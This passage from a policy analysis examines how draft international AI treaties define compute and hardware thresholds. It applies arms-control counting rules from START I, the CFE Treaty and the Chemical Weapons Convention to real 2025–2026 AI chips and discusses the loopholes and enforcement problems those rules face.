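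The drafters replied that most of the disagreement comes from their much lower limit on training, 10²⁴ operations, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* discusses. They also said the calculation should use 8-bit numbers, which by itself reduces the reader's figure from 64 to 32. A cluster of 64 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in six months.

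The assumption about algorithms matters more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, so assuming only a tenfold improvement over 50 years is not conservative.

By the same estimate, 16 could soon be too high. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about five H100-equivalents after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. By then it would cover some home computers. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. The earlier version of the definitions notes that 16 is twice the number *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

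One reason for a higher limit is that it would be easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that investigators could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. A facility of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on one study, in which a program searching satellite images for data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

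Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, and would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records and informants to find small clusters. These methods could work against companies and universities in a country whose government wants to comply, but are much weaker against a government that is hiding chips itself. In practice, the limit for that government is the size of facility that other countries can detect, and 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a banned training run in little more than a day.

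### Definitions in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four focus on verification and set no thresholds. The four that set thresholds are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The H100 figures in the middle two rows are calculated from the proposals' limits on operations per second, assuming 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the figures would be half as large.

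| Proposal | Training regulated above | Training banned above | Hardware regulated above | Hardware banned above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ | – | – |

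The proposals' hardware thresholds for regulation differ by a factor of about 60, partly because the thresholds above which they would ban training as too dangerous differ by a factor of 1,000.

An earlier treaty text by Miotti and Wasil, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, bans training above 10²⁴ operations and regulates it above 10²¹. It defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above the lower limit. This excludes little, since one H100 could perform 10²¹ 8-bit operations in about 12 days at half its peak speed. The parties must report "large concentrations" of such hardware, but the text does not define "large".

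Miotti and Wasil also define an operation as a 32-bit one and give no rule for converting shorter formats. Under a literal reading, a model trained entirely with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers would have used no operations. The drafters presumably intended some conversion. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by counting every operation regardless of its bit length.

Some proposals define hardware without numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an AI chip as one that "efficiently" performs the operations needed to develop or run AI, and gives the H100 as an example. It distinguishes the chip from the accelerator (the circuit board that also holds the memory), the server, the cluster and the data centre. These distinctions would help a treaty specify what inspectors count, but the parties would still have to agree on what "efficiently" means. If the rules covered only data centres,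 as Baker assumed when estimating costs, whether a chip counted would depend on where it was.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because secret data centres would be hard to find. If inspectors tracked each chip from the factory, they would not first have to decide which chips belonged to the same cluster, but they would still need a definition of an AI chip to know which ones to track.

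The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, defines the AI it would ban by what it can do. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would cover an AI that was only as capable as people. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill, which has not become law, would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to the office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

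A definition based on abilities stays relevant as hardware changes, but regulators can test a system's abilities only after someone has built it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities too, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, they say. Under their definition, a superintelligence must be able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty removes the need to prove this by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence.

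### What the drafts borrow from arms control

Miotti and Wasil's preamble closely follows the wording of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with advanced AI in place of nuclear war. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a model for their own preamble and main prohibition. They also name several other agreements:

| Earlier agreement | What the MIRI draft takes from it |
| --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Inventories of limited items, and limits below what countries already have |
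| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | A numerical cap, in that case 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests |
| START I, 1991 | Exchange of site locations, and keeping limited items apart from similar ones |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Challenge inspections and procedures for settling disputes |

Most of these borrowings concern declarations and inspections, and the article that defines chips and clusters cites no precedent for its definitions. But its counting rule resembles START I's attribution rule, because each chip counts for a fixed amount whatever work it is doing. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed, much as an empty silo counted as a loaded one.

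Scher and colleagues also mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. They cite it as a precedent for covering large clusters first and smaller ones later. A treaty that followed this precedent closely might start with a limit near 10,000 H100-equivalents and lower it as detection improved. But they point out that a gradual approach would give countries more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

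## Treaty definitions applied to real AI hardware

The draft AI treaties give few examples of what their definitions cover, and most are easy cases. Applying the methods of older agreements to products from 2025 and 2026 reveals harder ones. The exercise below classifies these products under four rules simplified from the CFE Treaty, START I, the Wassenaar lists and the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government has classified them this way.

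NVIDIA makes three of the six products: the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 GPUs; the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs; and the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The others are the WSE-3 Turbo, a processor from the American company Cerebras that takes up almost a whole silicon wafer; Huawei's Ascend 950; and the main chip in Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the speeds, using a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 for an H100.

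| Product | Dense speed used, in trillion operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX B300 | 108,000 (4-bit) | 432,000 | 27.3 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,260,000 (8-bit) | 10,080,000 | 637 |
| RTX 5090 | 838 (8-bit) | 6,704 | 0.42 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 25,000 (16-bit) | 400,000 | 25.3 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 300 (8-bit) | 2,400 | 0.15 |

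Xu's (2025) keynote for Huawei, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, gives the Ascend's speed. Business Ghana's *PlayStation 5 Pro specifications thoroughly explained* reports the console's speed from a seminar by its designer.

NVIDIA lists the DGX B300 at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, labels that figure as sparse, so the dense speed is half as high. An inspector who mistook the listed speed for the dense speed would count the server as 36 H100s instead of 27.

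The sparse speed of Cerebras's wafer is ten times its dense speed, while NVIDIA's sparse speeds are usually twice its dense ones. Cerebras's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) advertises 250,000 trillion operations per second and 56 times the computing power of a B300. But The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that this is the sparse speed and that the dense speed is 25,000 trillion. By dense TPP, the wafer equals about seven B300s.

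### Four rules and six products

The type list covers all versions of the B300, Rubin, WSE-3 and Ascend 950. A chip that shares a listed chip's design but lacks high-bandwidth memory is classed as a look-alike and isn't counted. The attribution rule assigns every unit of a type the same number of H100-equivalents, and a chip becomes a new type only if its silicon changes. The threshold covers any processor with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, the figure in the US rules. The purpose test forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. It covers all hardware except where the holder intends it for permitted work and the amount of hardware fits that work.

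The purpose test gives no answer until someone owns the product, so the table assumes a holder for each.

| Product | Type list | Attribution, in H100-equivalents | Threshold | Purpose test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX B300 | 8 limited chips | 27.3 | Covered | Exempt in a hospital running a finished model |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 limited chips | 637 | Covered | Covered at a company training large models |
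| RTX 5090 | Look-alike | 0.42 | Covered | Exempt in a home computer |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 1 limited chip | 12.6 | Covered | Exempt at a cloud company that only generates text |
| Ascend 950 | Depends on the version | 0.51 | Covered | Exempt in an online shop's recommender system |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | Not listed | 0.15 | Not covered | Exempt in a living room |

Every rule covers the rack, but how much it adds depends on the rule. NVIDIA's previous rack, the DGX GB300, also has 72 GPUs, so the two racks would be equal under a list that counted chips. By TPP, the older rack equals 273 H100s and the newer one 637. The number of chips also depends on what is counted as a chip. The NVIDIA specifications for the new rack list 12 chips in each Rubin GPU, including memory, and 1,296 in the whole rack. In 2025 Xu compared Huawei's machines with a planned NVIDIA rack of 144 GPUs, which was apparently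 the same rack with the two processor dies in each package counted separately.

Each chip in the hospital's DGX B300 has 11 times the threshold TPP, so only the purpose test exempts the server. At half its peak 8-bit speed, the server would need about 21 months to perform 10²⁴ operations. That is slow but possible, so the quantity of hardware alone doesn't settle whether the exemption applies, and the hospital would have to show records.

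The rules split more evenly on the RTX 5090. It exceeds the threshold by 40%, but the type list treats it as a look-alike because it has ordinary graphics memory. A presentation by NVIDIA (2025) describes the gaming and data-centre versions of this generation as the "same architecture". The purpose test easily exempts a single card, which would need about 76 years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A test of the maker's purpose would be harder to apply, because the NVIDIA design document describes the chip as being for "gaming, content creation, and AI", and NVIDIA's *How GeForce RTX 50 Series GPUs Are Built to Supercharge Generative AI* promotes the cards for running image generators at home.

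The card's score also depends on the precision of the running total, which most definitions leave out. With 8-bit inputs, the card is twice as fast when it keeps the total in 16 bits instead of 32. A rule that required 32-bit totals and ignored 4-bit formats would give the card a TPP of 3,352, below the threshold.

Under the attribution rule, the WSE-3 Turbo counts for half its real capacity. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), the Turbo has the same number of cores and transistors as the 2024 WSE-3, and Cerebras doubled its speed by doubling the clock rate. START I recognised new missile types mainly by physical changes, and the silicon hasn't changed, so the Turbo keeps the older wafer's number, 12.6. That figure assumes that the older wafer's dense speed was also a tenth of its sparse speed. An equivalent of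 START I's restriction on missile tests would have to bar running a chip above its declared clock rate.

Huawei puts the same Ascend 950 die into two chips. Xu describes the 950PR as suited to reading prompts and running recommender systems, and the 950DT as suited to generating text and training. Both have the same TPP, so the threshold and the attribution rule treat them alike. How the type list classifies them depends on their memory. Huawei calls both kinds high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI, a research group, thinks the 950PR's is probably closer to the cheaper sort used in ordinary devices. If so, the 950PR is a look-alike and Huawei's customers could hold any number of them. The CFE Treaty had similar cases, such as the Mi-8 helicopter, which appears in the treaty's lists, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, among both the attack helicopters it limited and the support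 helicopters it did not.

The PS5 Pro console causes the least disagreement. *PS5 Pro Technical Seminar reveals new in-depth details on console* (PlayStation Blog, 2024) explains that it has machine-learning hardware for sharpening game images. Its attributed TPP of 2,400 is awkward, though, because it would make the console count for slightly more than an H20, NVIDIA's reduced-performance data-centre chip for China.

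### What an inspector would need to see

To use the type list, an inspector has to recognise each model. CFE countries photographed one example of each type, and versions that looked the same from outside needed no separate photographs. This method would fail for chips, because a heat sink hides the package and the two Ascends contain the same die. The inspector would need to see the bare package, or an X-ray of it, and removing the heat sink takes the machine out of service. Model names are not enough either. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* lists versions of NVIDIA's N1X computer chip with 5,120 and 6,144 processing cores under the same name.

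The attribution rule requires the same identification and a count of units. Inspectors don't need to check whether the machines are running, so this rule takes the least work to apply once both sides have agreed on a number for each type. An occasional speed test would show whether a type's speed had risen above its agreed number.

To apply a threshold, an inspector would have to measure the chip. The inspector would run a program that multiplies large dense tables of numbers in every format the chip supports, on a machine that lets the chip reach its highest clock rate. The choice of machine makes a large difference for the wafer. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* attributes the higher clock rate to a new rack that can deliver twice as much power, so a test in the older system might find only half the speed.

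The purpose test requires the most information: job logs, customer contracts and enough access to confirm that the logs match what the chips did. Companies would object to showing these. Baker thinks a treaty needs two main preparations, one of which is methods that let inspectors check AI hardware without seeing its owner's data. Inspectors would not need such access for small holdings. A PlayStation 5 Pro, for example, would take more than 200 years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

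### A cluster that is partly switched off

Suppose a company has 20 DGX B300 servers in one building. Twelve run normally, four are switched off to save electricity, and four have half their GPUs disabled by a firmware setting.

| Servers | Attributed capacity | Actual capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 running normally | 327 | 327 |
| 4 switched off | 109 | 0 |
| 4 with half their GPUs disabled | 109 | 55 |
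| Total, in H100-equivalents | 546 | 382 |

If the company's limit were 400 H100-equivalents, it would be within the limit by actual capacity and 146 above it by attributed capacity. New START's method favours the company. But adding warheads to missiles with spare places takes months, while the company could restart these servers in minutes, between inspections.

A second limit on everything in the building, like New START's limit on all launchers, would help. If that limit were 500, the company would have to remove two servers. The inspector could also check the electricity supply. NVIDIA lists the server's power consumption as about 14 kilowatts, so a building that can supply and cool 280 kilowatts can run all 20 servers, even if the meter shows lower use on the day of the inspection.

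For chips, attribution seems the better starting point. The owner could remove a switched-off server from the count by moving its GPUs to sealed storage, which takes some labour but can't be reversed without being noticed.

An attribution rule that counts every chip at its announced speed overstates capacity when the maker sells the chip at a lower speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), Huawei's card with the 950PR chip performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with the 2,000 trillion Huawei had announced for the chip. Epoch AI cites a plan to ship 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026. If all of them went into such cards, the rule would overstate China's capacity by the equivalent of about 83,000 H100s. China would want the chips counted at the card's speed, and the United States would ask whether changing a setting could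 restore the announced speed.

Some disabled circuits should probably not count. The RTX 5090 has 170 of its design's 192 processor blocks switched on, and Cerebras builds spare cores into its wafers so that it can bypass defects. Many of the unused parts don't work. Counting them would include capacity that owners can never use, but excluding them requires confidence that the maker disabled them permanently.

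### Loopholes in who holds chips, and when

Most of the loopholes in the older agreements have some equivalent for chips, and relabelling is among the closest. A government could assign racks to an intelligence service and argue that an AI agreement covers only commercial data centres, as the Soviet Union did with its naval tanks. A company could similarly describe a cluster as a recommender system. To counter this, an agreement could state from the start that chips count no matter who holds them. Military and intelligence agencies would then have to declare their computers. They would resist, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

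Before signing a worldwide agreement, a party could fly chips to non-member countries. This would be easier than moving tanks east of the Urals, as the Soviet Union did before signing the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. A party could also stockpile parts. Epoch AI estimates that memory Huawei had left from 2024, plus memory it smuggled in 2025, could supply about 430,000 more of its older Ascend 910C chips. A count of finished chips at the end of 2025 would have missed this memory.

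To account for hidden chips, negotiators could set the baseline from the sales records of foundries and memory makers, going back several years before the talks. Those records are commercial secrets, and they won't match the declarations of a country that bought chips through smugglers. That country would have to admit the smuggling or begin the agreement with a false declaration. The damage from hidden chips is limited because they lose much of their relative value while makers keep doubling chip speeds, but they would keep that value if the agreement also froze chip development.

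The CFE Treaty's exceptions for manufacture, export and research would work badly for AI chips. Server makers run finished racks to test them, and a factory testing 20 Vera Rubin racks at once would have 12,700 H100-equivalents running, enough for 10²⁴ operations in about 22 hours at half speed. The research exception is a bigger problem, since the training run that the agreement forbids may itself be research. A workable rule would allow a research exception only up to a small fixed amount, and would count a chip once a packaging company joined the processor to its memory. The Cerebras wafer has its memory built in, so it would have to count when it left the foundry. This rule would require permanent monitoring at the packaging plants. Baker lists continuous monitoring of a site's exits among the methods that nuclear agreements have used. Export stock is simpler, because boxed chips can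 stay under seal, subject to a cap and a time limit.

### Loopholes in how chips count

Negotiators could agree on counting rules for chips as generous as New START's for bombers. Even a unit that looks neutral can undercount one side's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26. If each country were allowed a million chips of its own make, the American chips would have 6.6 times the capacity of the Chinese ones. Counting chips would therefore favor the United States, while counting total processing performance (TPP) would favor China.

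China might want Huawei's chips to count for less than their rated speed, even under TPP. Epoch AI thinks these chips achieve less of their rated speed because their software is less mature. But software improves after a treaty is signed, and a lower count written into the text would remain. A treaty could avoid this problem by counting every chip at its highest dense rating, with no adjustments. That would overstate the capacity of anyone who trains with 16-bit numbers, because a Vera Rubin rack would count as 637 H100s but be worth only 291 for that training.

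Reversible conversion is also a problem for AI chips, since changing a chip's settings is quicker than welding ammunition racks into a troop carrier. The CFE Treaty allowed owners only 40 months to make that conversion, which at least kept them from using it indefinitely. Clock rates are harder to police than most settings because operators have ordinary reasons to change them, such as slowing chips to save power. The WSE-3 also shows that a new power supply can double the speed of an existing design.

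A strict counter-rule would rate every chip at the highest speed shown for the same silicon. Owners could then exceed the limit without changing their hardware. On the day Cerebras announced the Turbo, a laboratory with one older WSE-3 would have gone from 12.6 to 25.3 H100-equivalents, above the draft treaty's limit of 16, even though its machine couldn't run at the higher speed.

Designers would build products just under any limit, as NVIDIA did with the H20. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, for example, would create demand for four-GPU servers, each in a different building. Each B300 counts as 3.4 H100-equivalents, so four total 13.6 and five total 17. The best remedy is to remove the advantage of staying just under the limit by counting every listed chip toward a national total, wherever it is. Four separate four-GPU servers would then add as much to the total as two eight-GPU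 servers. This would require registering chips individually, including thousands in offices and universities that a cluster limit would not cover.

### New chips, small chips and vetoes

New types of chip would arrive faster than new types of weapon have for any treaty commission. Xu promised a new series of Huawei's Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last, and other makers release chips on their own schedules. START I had a counting rule for new missiles, and a chip agreement could likewise give each new chip a provisional performance figure, perhaps based on its silicon area and the best performance per square millimetre achieved so far.

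The rule would produce crude counts. If a Rubin GPU has two processor dies of the largest printable size, about 850 square millimetres each, its TPP is at least 82 per square millimetre. At that rate, the WSE-3 Turbo would provisionally count as 240 H100s, more than nine times its rating. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950's processor at about 800 square millimetres, so it would count as 4.2 H100s, eight times its rating. Overcounts this large would give makers a strong reason to submit their chips for testing. But the rule would be hardest on a country with older factories, and China would presumably see it that way.

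Huawei already has a product line that joins small chips into one machine. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s in 160 cabinets, for a total of about 4,100 H100-equivalents. A system that large would be easy to detect, but a cluster just over 16 H100-equivalents would be harder to find, since it would need only 32 Ascend 950s, 38 RTX 5090s or 106 consoles.

Counting everything in one building would catch such collections, along with a gaming café that has 40 good computers and a shop with 106 consoles in its stockroom. A memory limit could also catch consumer products. *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026) reports that the N1X went on sale in October 2026. Computers with this processor can have 128 GB of memory, so eleven of them would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB if memory that the processor shares with ordinary programs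 counts. An agreement could exempt consumer products unless they were mounted in racks or linked to work together. Inspectors would then have to find out how the machines were connected, and a party could keep unlinked stocks of gaming cards as a reserve.

A party could also use a veto to keep its newest chip off the list, as Russia has kept chip controls off the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. With speeds doubling every year, a two-year delay would let it deploy chips four times as fast as the newest ones listed. Automatic coverage would prevent this by letting the parties argue only about the number assigned to each chip, as Vaddi and Acton proposed for new strategic weapons. But the other side could then use its veto to stop a fair number from replacing an inflated provisional one. An independent laboratory's result could take effect without a vote, but only if both governments agreed in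 advance to accept a number that neither controlled.

### The case against the analogy

A critic could accept all these counter-rules and still reject the comparison with weapons. Arms control limits weapons or the vehicles that carry them, so scrapping a tank removes the threat it posed. AI chips produce a model, which its owner can copy to hardware that no definition covers and keep using after the rack that trained it is dismantled. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 39 GB in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, so it would fit on an N1X laptop.

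The numerical limits in a chip agreement would also become outdated much faster than the CFE Treaty's thresholds for tanks. If training costs fall by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the parties would have to keep lowering their limit while the products under it became faster and more common.

There is also no natural gap in performance between single data-centre and consumer chips. Huawei's Ascend 950, which is sold for data centres, has a TPP only 19% higher than that of the consumer RTX 5090. ABC News' *Nvidia bets on AI personal computers with new 'superchip' powering Windows laptops* (2026) describes the N1X's launch as a bet on AI in personal computers, so the purposes of the two kinds of chip are converging too, whereas very few civilians needed a T-72 tank.

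The last of these objections is the easiest to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same problem with industrial chemicals, and its thresholds decide only what companies must declare and open to inspection. A threshold for that purpose needs only a gap between groups of machines, and the gap here is large. The Vera Rubin rack has 4,200 times the TPP of the console. A threshold anywhere in the middle of that range would be somewhat arbitrary but would misclassify few of the machines that matter most.

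The ability to copy trained models limits what a chip treaty could achieve, but it is not a reason to think the treaty's definitions would fail. Such a treaty could slow the training of new models but do very little about existing ones. START I had a similar limit, since it reduced launchers without removing anyone's knowledge of how to build them. A government that mainly fears existing models should consider controls on the models themselves.

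The hardest problem is that the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in two years a single DGX B300 could train a model that would take nine of them today. Nothing in the weapons treaties matches this, and Baker's history of nuclear verification helps only with the first version of an agreement. Baker found that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI agreement could begin with racks and large servers and add smaller machines later. But nuclear inspectors had decades to widen their coverage, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall that fast.
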